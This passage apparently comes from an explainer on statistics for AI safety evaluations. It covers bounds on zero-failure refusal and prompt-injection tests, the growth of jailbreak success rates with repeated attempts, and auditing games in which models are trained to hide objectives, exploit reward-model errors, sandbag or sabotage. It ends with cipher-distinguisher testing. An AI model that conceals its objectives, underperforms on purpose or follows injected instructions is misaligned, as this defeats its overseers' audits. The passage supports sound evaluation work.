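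The first row of the table also applies to another of Li and colleagues' results. They compared two cache designs meant to stop an attacker from deliberately pushing a victim's data out of the cache. In 20 simulated runs of the newer design, Mirage, this never happened, and they wrote that they had at least 95% confidence of seeing "zero" such events. The runs don't support that claim, because at 95% confidence they show only that the event occurs in fewer than 13.9% of runs, so it could still occur in one run out of eight. Li and colleagues add that an analytical model from Mirage's designers had predicted the result, and that model is a much better reason than the 20 runs to believe that the event is very rare.

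### What a prior adds

After n failures and no successes, a uniform prior on the success rate gives the posterior Beta(1, n + 1), whose 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). This equals the exact bound for n + 1 failures, so the Bayesian and exact bounds for n failures are nearly equal.

The Jeffreys prior gives a bound of roughly 1.9/n, about a third lower than the exact bound, because it puts more weight near 0. The Jeffreys bound also has worse coverage. If the true success probability is just above 0.019, then 100 attempts all fail 15% of the time, and each time the Jeffreys bound is too low. Someone with good reason to think that most attacks of this kind never work may accept that error rate. A vendor who wants to convince a sceptical customer should use the exact bound.

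The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), gives no upper bound when every attempt fails, although it may seem the most neutral choice because it adds no imaginary successes or failures to the data. After n failures, its posterior density would be proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹/p. The area under that curve near p = 0 is infinite, so no scaling makes the total probability 1 and there is no posterior. Using a prior close to Haldane's doesn't help. With Beta(0.01, 0.01), the 95% upper bound after a single failed attempt is about 0.006, whereas the exact bound is 0.95. For any number of failed attempts, the bound shrinks towards 0 as the two parameters do.

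### A perfect score in a system card

AI developers publish safety test results for new models in system cards, which now report zero failures on many tests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers 300 election-related prompts that violate the company's rules. The model declined all of them, and Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 100% without an upper bound on the failure rate. If the prompts are a random sample of such requests, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate at which the model would comply is 0.0099, or just under 1%.

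The refusal rate on 300 harmless prompts was 0.17%, or half a prompt, so Anthropic probably ran each prompt more than once. The extra runs do not safely lower the bound, because repeated runs of one prompt tend to turn out alike and there are still only 300 different prompts.

The bound also covers only requests like the ones tested. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of 120 longer conversations about elections in which a simulated user gradually escalated. A 1% bound on the failure rate for direct requests is therefore compatible with a 9% failure rate when users escalate gradually.

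Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the exact upper bound on that rate is 2.3%, which is low but still too high to call the problem solved.

In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives a margin of error beside most rates but none beside 0% or 100%. One entry, 99.90% ± 0.15%, extends above 100%, as Wald intervals can. The Wald margin for a perfect score would be zero. Omitting that margin is better than printing "± 0%", but readers may still think the result is certain. Reporting the election prompts as "100% of 300 (95% lower bound 99.0%)" would have avoided this.

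Even a very low bound depends on who was attacking. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.05% per attempt, but Willison objected that the failed attempts do not guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The 6,000 attempts are a sample of what the participants could think of, and a better attacker's attempts would come from a different population.

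### An attacker with thousands of attempts

A bound of 3% per attempt may sound reassuring, but attackers can automate their attempts. If each one succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, then after n failures and no successes, the exact 95% upper bound on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). After 100 failures, this bound is 26% for 10 attempts, 95% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance of any success is below 5%, the tester would need about 58 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make, or about 58,400 for an attacker who makes 1,000.

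These are worst cases that the data do not exclude, not forecasts. A forecast requires a prior, and the choice of prior matters more for a forecast than it did for the bounds. After 100 failures, the uniform prior gives a 91% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts, and the Jeffreys prior gives 70%.

### Targets that are not equally vulnerable

All of this assumes a single success probability. A jailbreak test normally covers many harmful requests, and a model may refuse some of them far more reliably than others. Suppose a test makes one attempt at each request and 3% succeed. This result cannot show whether every request has a success probability of 0.03 or whether attempts always succeed on three requests in a hundred and never on the rest. In the first case, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each request will break about 95% of them. In the second, the attacker will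 break 3%, however many attempts they make.

Published results lie in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. In a test of Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent, Anthropic allowed an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that same chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios, but it broke 13. In each of the remaining 27, all 200 attempts failed, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate per attempt.

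The formula therefore overstates the risk when someone applies the average success probability to repeated attempts at one target. It is still correct for an attacker who doesn't care which target the attack succeeds against and picks a new one at random each time, because every attempt then has the average success probability.

Estimating each target's risk only from its own observed success rate leads to the opposite error. A request with a success probability of 0.002 has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, in which case its estimated risk is zero. Yet an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

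### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tackle both errors with a method called SABER. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed success probability, that these probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests, and that repeated attempts at a request are independent. The Beta distribution here describes real differences between requests, whereas a prior describes uncertainty about one number, but the algebra is the same. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over the distribution gives the share of requests that survive N attempts:

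1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

Here ASR@N is the share of requests broken within N attempts, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For large N, the right-hand side is nearly a constant times N^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived this power law. The exponent α describes how many requests have success probabilities close to 0, and these requests determine ASR@N when N is large.

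SABER estimates α from the number of successes on each request in n attempts, then extrapolates from the share already broken:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Making ten times as many attempts leaves 69% of the surviving requests unbroken with a fitted α of 0.16, and 15% with a fitted α of 0.81.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges of success. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true success probability. In one combination, the true rate was 75.2%,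 SABER predicted 74.3%, and the simpler method predicted 63.4%. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, in a combination where the true rate was 88.6%.

The "100 attempts" are per request, so each prediction used 15,900 attempts in all. The test also shows that single attempts can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

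Assuming a Beta distribution is convenient but not always right. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the distribution at the 0.05 level for 9 of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests on which attacks almost always or almost never succeeded. A Beta distribution also gives no weight to a success probability of exactly 0, so the model predicts that every request eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that includes a share of unbreakable requests, so ASR@N levels off below 100%. However, a hundred failures can't distinguish an unbreakable request from one with a success probability of 0.0001, and the two cases diverge over thousands of attempts. SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

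Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the same kind of model. They explain why it is better than the usual method until then, which was to fit a straight line to the success rates on a logarithmic scale. The points on such a line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the power law that the line assumes may not yet hold at the small attempt counts available. Kazdan and colleagues also suggest using more of the attempts on the hardest requests. Their method assumes fresh attempts with a fixed success probability, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the prompt.

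### Forecasting without a single success

SABER works only if some attempts succeed. If every attempt at every request fails, the best-fitting α is 0, and the formula predicts an ASR of 0 for any number of attempts. The Haldane prior has the same problem. Of these methods, only the exact bound gives a sensible answer in this case.

A tester with access to the model's output probabilities can learn more from failed attacks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how probable a harmful answer was for each query, even when the model did not produce one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so the tester can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly. A hundred failed jailbreaks then yield a hundred small probabilities, some much larger than others, instead of a hundred zeros.

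Jones and colleagues used the ten highest probabilities in a set of 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested the method on Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. The forecast depends on only ten queries, so it can change considerably with the choice of test set. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

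## Four audit teams, three successes: the effect of the prior

Jones and colleagues could put tens of thousands of queries to a model, but a team of human auditors may take days to produce a single success or failure on one model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports four such results, three of them successes.

Their experiment was an auditing game, in which a red team trains a language model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams try to find out what it is. The objective here involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters and make systematic errors. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the red team trained the model to exploit known errors of this kind and not to reveal that it was doing so.

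*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the fourth team had only API access, so it could send prompts and read replies but not inspect the model's internals. It also had no access to the training data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that success relied heavily on those data.

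### Three claims of different strength

The safest claim is that the teams did better than blind guessing. Nobody knows the chance rate, which here is how often a team would name the right objective without examining the model. But if that rate is q, the probability of at least three successes in four is

P(3 or 4 successes) = 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

This p-value is about 0.0005 if q is 0.05, and about 4 in a million if q is 0.01. It stays below 0.05 until q reaches 0.249, and a blind guess at so specific an objective would surely succeed much less than a quarter of the time. The game's rules can raise the chance rate, though. A team allowed ten different guesses, each with a 2% chance of being right, would succeed 20% of the time, and the p-value for three successes in four would then be 0.027.

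It is much harder to estimate how often such teams succeed, because the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.19 to 0.99. The data are therefore consistent with an audit that usually fails and with one that almost always succeeds. The 15 successes in 20 trials had the same observed share, 0.75, but an interval of 0.51 to 0.91. The chance rate is so low that four trials can give overwhelming evidence against guessing, but narrowing the interval would take more trials, however low the chance rate.

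The interval also assumes that all four teams had the same probability of success, which is doubtful because one had less access. All three teams with training data succeeded, which gives an interval of 0.29 to 1, while the other team failed, which gives an interval of 0 to 0.975.

The claim that access made the difference is the weakest of the three. Given that one team failed, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that it would be the team with limited access. If access had no effect, the failure was equally likely to fall on any of the four teams, so the p-value is 1/4. No result with three successes could have given a smaller one. With only one team on limited access, reaching 0.05 would require 20 teams in all, with that team the only one to fail. Four teams with full access and four without would be a far better design. If access had no effect, a perfect split would have a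 probability of 1 in 70, as in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment.

Even a perfect split would not show which kind of access mattered, because the fourth team lacked both the training data and the model's internals. Access still quite plausibly helped, since training data can contain direct traces of what a model learned. A reader may believe the claim for that reason, but the count of teams adds little support.

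### Priors as imagined trials

With only four trials, the choice of prior matters a great deal. Since a Beta(a, b) prior counts as a extra successes and b extra failures, the posterior mean after x successes in n real trials is

(a + x)/(a + b + n)

This is also the probability that the next team succeeds. The prior has the weight of a + b trials, so a prior with a + b = 10 outweighs the four observed trials.

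The table shows the results for three successes in four audits under four priors. The sceptical prior represents someone who expects about one audit in ten to succeed. The informed prior represents someone who has seen six successes in eight comparable audits, which are hypothetical.

| Prior | Posterior after 3 of 4 | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that p is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
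| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.95 | 81% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(3.5, 1.5) | 0.70 | 0.28 to 0.97 | 84% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | Beta(4, 10) | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.54 | 5% |
| Informed, Beta(6, 2) | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 97% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give nearly the same result, but the sceptic and the informed reader reach opposite conclusions about whether most teams would succeed. More data would shrink these differences. After 150 successes in 200 trials, the posterior mean would be 0.72 under the sceptical prior and 0.75 under the uniform one.

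### When each prior is defensible

The uniform prior is reasonable when there are no comparable earlier trials and readers disagree about what to expect. But it isn't neutral on every question. It gives a 95% probability that p is above 0.05, which someone who thinks hidden objectives are nearly impossible to find would reject.

The case for the Jeffreys prior is mostly technical, because it gives the same answer whether one works with the success probability or a transformation of it, such as the odds. It makes sense as a convention, but few people would say it describes what they believe.

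A sceptical prior suits a decision in which too much trust would be harmful, such as whether a passed audit can replace other safeguards. The sceptic should be able to explain where the prior's ten imagined trials came from. Under Beta(1, 9), the probability of three or more successes in four was only 1.4%, so the result should also make the sceptic ask whether the prior was too pessimistic or too confident.

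An informed prior must be based on actual earlier trials that resemble the new ones. Six successes against models that did not try to hide anything would be weak evidence about audits of a model trained to conceal its objective. An analyst who thinks the earlier audits are only partly relevant can give them less weight, for instance by counting six successes and two failures as three successes and one failure.

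### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation under several priors and reports which conclusions stay the same. This works best when the analyst starts from a particular claim and picks priors that readers might hold.

The choice of prior hardly matters for the claim that p is above 0.05, since all four priors give it a posterior probability above 99%. But the probability that p is above 1/2 ranges from 5% to 97% depending on the prior, so anyone reporting the result should state that the data don't settle whether it is.

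It is often more informative to ask how sceptical a reader would have to be to reject a claim. Adding one imagined success and three imagined failures to the observed 3 of 4 gives Beta(4, 4), which is symmetric around 1/2, so a very mild sceptic ends up undecided about whether most teams would succeed. The claim that p is above 0.05 withstands much more scepticism. A reader who starts with one imagined success and 25 imagined failures is 72% sure that p is below 0.05, and the four audits reduce that to about 5%.

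### Why the prior comes first

An analyst who picks a prior after seeing three successes in four can get almost any answer in the last column of the table. The result can also shape the prior less deliberately. Suppose the analyst concludes from the result that audits tend to work, and so adds three imagined successes and one imagined failure to the uniform prior. This counts the same four teams twice, so the posterior becomes Beta(7, 3) and the probability that p is above 1/2 rises from 81% to 91%.

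The remedy is to write down the prior, with reasons, before the first trial. It is too late to do that for the 2025 audit, because anyone choosing a prior now already knows the result. The four priors above were also chosen with the result known. In such cases, reporting the range of answers is better than picking one as the headline.

### Bayes factors

Sometimes the question is whether there is any signal at all, and the chance rate is an exact number. The 15 correct guesses in 20 at a chance rate of 1/2 are such a case. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

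Bayes factor = P(data if there is a signal) / P(data if only chance is at work)

A distinguisher that is purely guessing gets exactly 15 of 20 trials right with probability 0.0148. The probability of 15 if there is a signal depends on which values of p the signal hypothesis allows. If it allows every value from 0 to 1 equally, all 21 possible counts are equally probable, so 15 has a probability of 1/21, or 0.0476. The Bayes factor is 0.0476/0.0148, or about 3.2 in favour of a signal. If the signal hypothesis allows only values above 1/2, the Bayes factor is about 6.4, because the hypothesis no longer puts half its probability on distinguishers that are worse than chance. As with a one-sided test, the analyst must have chosen the direction beforehand.

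Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. With prior odds of 1 to 1, a Bayes factor of 3.2 gives a 76% probability of a signal, and 6.4 gives 86%. If only one distinguisher in ten works, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the larger Bayes factor gives only 41%.

The two-sided p-value for 15 of 20 is 0.041, which many readers would take as strong evidence. But the Bayes factor against guessing is at most 13.7, however one defines a signal. It reaches that value only under the hypothesis that the success probability p is exactly 0.75, which nobody could have known in advance. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 13.7 would still leave a 7% probability of pure guessing.

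### Why 98.7% and 76% can both be right

With a uniform prior on p and no special weight on 1/2, 15 successes in 20 trials give a 98.7% probability that p is above chance. The Bayes factor analysis also started from a uniform prior but gave a 76% probability of a real effect.

The two analyses differ in the prior probability they give to p being exactly 1/2. The continuous prior gives zero probability to any single value, including 1/2, so that analysis excludes pure guessing from the start. Its 98.7% is the probability that the distinguisher is better than chance, assuming it differs from chance, and the remaining 1.3% is the probability that it is worse. The other analysis gives exact chance a prior probability of one half, which falls to about 24% after 15 successes in 20 trials.

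The continuous analysis gives a result close to the ordinary p-value. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) shows this for binomial data, with a uniform prior and with much weaker Beta priors. For 15 of 20, the 1.3% is identical to the one-sided p-value if one counts only half the probability of getting exactly 15.

The comparison between teams with and without the training data has the same gap. If each group has its own success probability with a uniform prior, then after 3 of 3 and 0 of 1 there is a 93% probability that teams with the data do better. But the Bayes factor for two different probabilities against one shared probability is only 2.5, so a reader who started with even odds that access makes a difference would end at 71% that it does. I would not trust either number very far, because both rest on four teams and separate priors ignore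 that all the teams examined the same model.

The right prior depends on whether exact chance is a realistic possibility. It is realistic for a distinguisher facing fair hidden coin tosses, because most procedures that find nothing have a success probability of exactly 1/2, so a lump of prior probability there makes sense. If an experimenter already knows that a small leak exists, the continuous prior is better. A lump at 1/2 can also stand in for a narrow range around it, since no one could tell 0.50 from 0.51 with 20 trials. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that physicists often use a point hypothesis in this way.

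### The same p-value with more trials

*Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) works through an example with 524 successes in 985 trials. The observed share is 0.532, and the two-sided p-value against 1/2 is about 0.048, close to the 0.041 for 15 successes in 20 trials. However, the Bayes factor with a uniform alternative is 3.3 in favour of chance.

This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. In 985 trials, a share only 0.032 away from 1/2 gives a p-value of 0.048, whereas in 20 trials it takes a deviation of about 0.25. The uniform alternative spreads its probability over all values of p, most of which would have produced a share much further from 1/2 than 0.532. The observed result is therefore improbable under pure guessing, but even less probable under the uniform alternative. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which the Bayes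 factor favours chance more and more strongly, without limit, as the sample grows and the p-value stays the same.

An attacker who expected a weak signal would not have spread the prior evenly up to 1, and a prior concentrated near 1/2 would have given a different Bayes factor. A Bayes factor is therefore uninterpretable unless the report states the alternative. This dependence on the prior is also a reason to print an interval beside the Bayes factor. For 524 of 985, the 95% interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.56, so any signal is small. For 15 of 20, the signal could be tiny or very large.

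### Later audits with more runs

Human audits are hard to repeat. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) explains that auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. Anthropic built AI agents to do the auditing instead, since any number of them can start from the same state.

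On the game from the 2025 audit, one such agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. A system that ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings reached 42%. If each human team had a 13% chance of success, the probability of three or more successes in four would be 0.8%, so the humans probably did better than the single agent. With a 42% chance, that probability would be 20%, so four teams are too few to show whether the humans did better than the pooled system. Anthropic used this game while developing the agents, so their scores may be higher than they would be on a new game.

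The company's summary gives these percentages without intervals or numbers of runs. A rate of 13% could come from 2 runs in 15, with an exact interval of 2% to 40%, or from 130 in 1,000, with an interval of 11% to 15%. The summary does give a count for another agent, which found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, so a reader can calculate the interval (35% to 93%).

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. But repeated runs on one model don't show how well a method finds other objectives. AuditBench addresses this with 56 models, made by training 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four ways. An AI investigator audits each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It submits up to ten guesses per audit, and another model judges whether any is right.

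Sheshadri and colleagues say they chose 16 runs to get reliable estimates, but in the text they report the success rates without intervals. Sixteen runs are enough to detect large differences. On one model trained to oppose AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat alone (exact interval 0.00 to 0.30) and in 8 of 16 when it could also see features extracted from the model's internals (0.25 to 0.75). Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.015, but the success rate with the extra tool is still very uncertain. They also picked this example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool, so the p-value overstates the evidence against chance.

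Each set of tools has 896 runs. The best set succeeded in 58.0% of them, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat. The runs aren't independent, because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the 35.5% would be about 3 points. In the worst case, where all 64 runs on a behaviour went the same way, the 896 runs would be equivalent to 14 independent ones, and the margin for a new set of behaviours would be about 25 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Comparisons between sets of tools are more precise, because every set was tested on the same 56 models.

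In AuditBench, the three best tools only sent the model text and read its output. Tools that used the model's internals helped the investigator on some models and made it worse on others. These results are consistent with the 2025 audit, where the failing team lacked the training data as well as access to internals, but they are a good reason not to conclude from one team's failure that such access is necessary. Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power separately in three simulated auditing tasks. Access to internals mattered most for detecting whether a developer had manipulated the evidence, and much less for measuring bias.

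Some recent audits are still as small as the first. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, and Taylor and colleagues call the second result worse than chance. But coin tosses would get two or fewer right half the time, so that result is no evidence that the team was worse than a coin. Taylor and colleagues do say that ten models (five of them from a practice game) and a single team can't support statistical guarantees.

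*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite result. One auditor, working with an AI agent, correctly sorted all five models into three saboteurs and two harmless ones. Random guessing would get all five right 1 time in 32, or 1 time in 10 if the auditor knew that there were three saboteurs. The paper gives 90% confidence intervals for the models' average scores but none for the five correct answers. The one-sided 95% bounds are a detection rate of at least 0.37, from 3 of 3 saboteurs caught, and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.78, from no false alarms on two harmless models.

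## Neural-network distinguishers for ciphertexts: weak signals and many tests

A neural network that sorts ciphertexts can make millions of guesses, enough to detect signals that the auditor could not have found by sorting only five models. But researchers who study ciphers this way tend to run dozens of tests, and some may look significant by luck.

### Training a network to tell ciphertexts apart

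Calderon and colleagues, who detected the tiny bias in the old cipher RC4, gave their networks encryptions of a fixed all-zero message and encryptions of random messages. Each network learned from labelled examples and then guessed the labels of new ones.

Kim, Vasudevan and colleagues introduced this method in *Cryptanalysis via Machine Learning Based Information Theoretic Metrics* (2025), using two sizes of network, one reused key and 20,000 test items per scheme. Calderon and colleagues used four networks per scheme and repeated the experiment in three runs with new keys. Each run had 200,000 test items, or 10 million for RC4. They compared the number of correct guesses with chance using two-sided exact binomial tests, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

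The binomial test works however the network learned. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, explain that if both kinds of item come from the same distribution, a classifier's number of correct guesses on new items follows the binomial distribution with p = 1/2. The items must be new because a network can memorise the ones it trained on. *Evaluating PQC KEMs, Combiners, and Cascade Encryption via Adaptive IND-CPA Testing*, another version of the study with two networks and one run per scheme, describes separate data sets for training the networks, deciding when to stop training, and running the test.

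The networks guessed correctly about 50% of the time on ML-KEM and HQC, two schemes for agreeing on a secret key that the US standards agency NIST chose because they should resist quantum computers. They clearly detected the widely used cipher AES when its counter repeated. In counter mode, AES combines the message with a stream of bits computed from the key and a counter, so when the counter repeats, the all-zero message produces the same ciphertexts again. On RC4, 50.12% to 50.16% of the networks' guesses were correct, which is the tiny but overwhelmingly significant advantage reported earlier.

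### Ninety tests at once

The study also covers cascade encryption, which encrypts a message with one cipher and then encrypts the result with another. The table for these experiments has 90 p-values, five for each of 18 cipher combinations. Four of the five come from neural-network tests and one from a chi-squared test, a conventional check of whether observed frequencies match expected ones.

The smallest of the 90 p-values is 0.0045. On its own, it would be significant at the 0.01 level that Calderon and colleagues use. But if all 90 null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.01 is

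1 − 0.99⁹⁰ = 0.595

So a researcher who tested 90 perfect ciphers would announce at least one break about 60% of the time. The smallest p-value would be 0.0045 or less in a third of such experiments.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.01/90, or about 0.00011. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if each of 90 tests has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.01/90, the probability of any false alarm is at most 0.01. Equivalently, one can multiply each p-value by 90 and compare the result with 0.01. The smallest p-value becomes 0.41, so there is no evidence that any of the combinations leaks.

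This argument does not require independent tests, which matters because the five tests of each combination involve the same pair of ciphers. If those five always agreed, there would effectively be only 18 tests, and the probability of a false alarm without a correction would be 17% instead of 60%. The Bonferroni guarantee holds in both cases, though the correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap this much.

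The version with two networks used the 0.01 level without correcting for multiple tests. It contains 62 tests, excluding those on plain RSA, which is known to be insecure and which both networks recognised every time. None of the 62 was significant, but even if every scheme were perfect, that many independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.01, and so an apparent break, about 46% of the time. One network scored 50.26% on HQC, with a p-value of 0.02. That might have been worth following up if it had been the only test, but it is unremarkable among 62. The best check on such a result is a new run with new data, and in the larger study the networks' accuracy on HQC was about 50%.

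Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and can detect more. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, where α is the overall significance level. If that one passes, it compares the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that fails and counts all the earlier ones as significant.

Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.20, and α is 0.01. Bonferroni compares all four with 0.0025, so only the first is significant. Holm compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.0033, the third with 0.005 and the fourth with 0.01, so the first three are significant.

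To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Before the method first rejects a true null, it can have rejected at most the m − m₀ false ones, so the threshold at that step is at most α/m₀. A wrong rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true nulls to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, which has probability at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

Holm doesn't change the results in the cascade table, because the smallest p-value already fails the first comparison. It helps when some of the schemes are clearly broken, because each detection makes the next threshold less strict. Holm needs no extra assumptions and never detects fewer schemes than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for the tests themselves. With either method, m must count every test the researchers ran, including those left unreported.

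### How many trials a weak signal needs

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real signals harder to detect. The number of trials a study needs depends mostly on the distinguisher's advantage over chance, ε.

With n trials and no signal, the observed share has a standard error of 1/(2√n). A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires a share of about 1/2 + 1.645/(2√n). For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true success probability has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, because a normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.842 standard deviations with probability 0.8. This gives

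ε = (1.645 + 0.842)/(2√n), so n ≈ 1.55/ε²

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of trials needed. The table compares these numbers with what an exact test can detect in 20 trials, where significance requires at least 15 correct guesses.

| True success probability | Trials needed for 80% power | Power with 20 trials | Average observed share when 20 trials give a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
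| 75% | 25 | 62% | 81% |
| 60% | 155 | 13% | 78% |
| 55% | 620 | 6% | 77% |
| 50.12% | about 1.1 million | 2% | 77% |

The formula assumes that a signal does not change the standard error, which is slightly wrong when the signal is strong. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive a power formula without this simplification, and it gives 23 trials for a success probability of 75%. The exact binomial test gives a similar result, with a power of 80% at 23 trials. At 25 trials the power falls to 73%, because the number of correct guesses required rises from 16 to 18. Experiments this small therefore need an exact power calculation for several values of n.

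Counting correct guesses is also not always the most efficient way to detect a difference. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) studied the simpler problem of telling apart two normal distributions with different means. For that problem, a test based on the classifier's accuracy had power of the best possible order of magnitude, but it may be less powerful than a purpose-built test by a small constant factor.

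Stricter thresholds need more data. Detecting a success probability of 50.12% with 80% power at the two-sided level of 0.01/90 takes about 3.8 million trials, but the three runs provided only 600,000 test items for schemes other than RC4. With that many items, even an uncorrected two-sided test at 0.01 would detect a 50.12% distinguisher only about a quarter of the time.

This affects how to interpret the results for ML-KEM and HQC. If a network gets exactly half of 600,000 items right, the 95% interval for its success probability is 49.87% to 50.13%. That rules out a success probability of 50.5%, but it does not firmly rule out a leak as small as RC4's. With the 20,000 items that Kim and colleagues used, even the more lenient one-sided 5% test would reach 80% power only for success probabilities of about 50.9% or more.

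### What twenty trials can exclude

Suppose a distinguisher gets 14 of 20 trials right, just short of significance. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its success probability is 0.86, so the experiment rules out a nearly perfect distinguisher but not one that is right 80% of the time. Even a score of 10 out of 20, the most likely result of guessing, has an upper bound of 0.70. That score is still compatible with a success probability of 0.65, which would be a serious failure for any cipher.

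A result of "no significant difference from chance in 20 trials" excludes only strong distinguishers. If the true success probability is 60%, the test misses it 87% of the time. For RC4, a 20-trial test would be practically worthless, because its chance of a significant result would be 2%, almost the same as its false-alarm rate. Researchers who report a null result should include the upper bound on the success probability, which shows how strong the distinguisher could still be.

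### Why significant results from small studies are too large

The last column of the table shows that statistically significant results can also overstate the advantage. When the true success probability is 60%, the 20-trial experiments that reach significance have an average observed share of 78%. Their average advantage is 28 percentage points, which is 2.8 times the true advantage of 10 points.

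This happens because only scores of 15 or more are significant, so every significant result shows an advantage of at least 25 points, however small the real one is. A distinguisher with a success probability of 60% therefore needs a good deal of luck to reach significance, and that luck inflates the estimate of its advantage. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The size of the exaggeration depends mainly on power. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power of a collection of clinical trials at 13%, the same as in the 60% example. It calculates that significant results at that power exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the exaggeration always grows as power falls.

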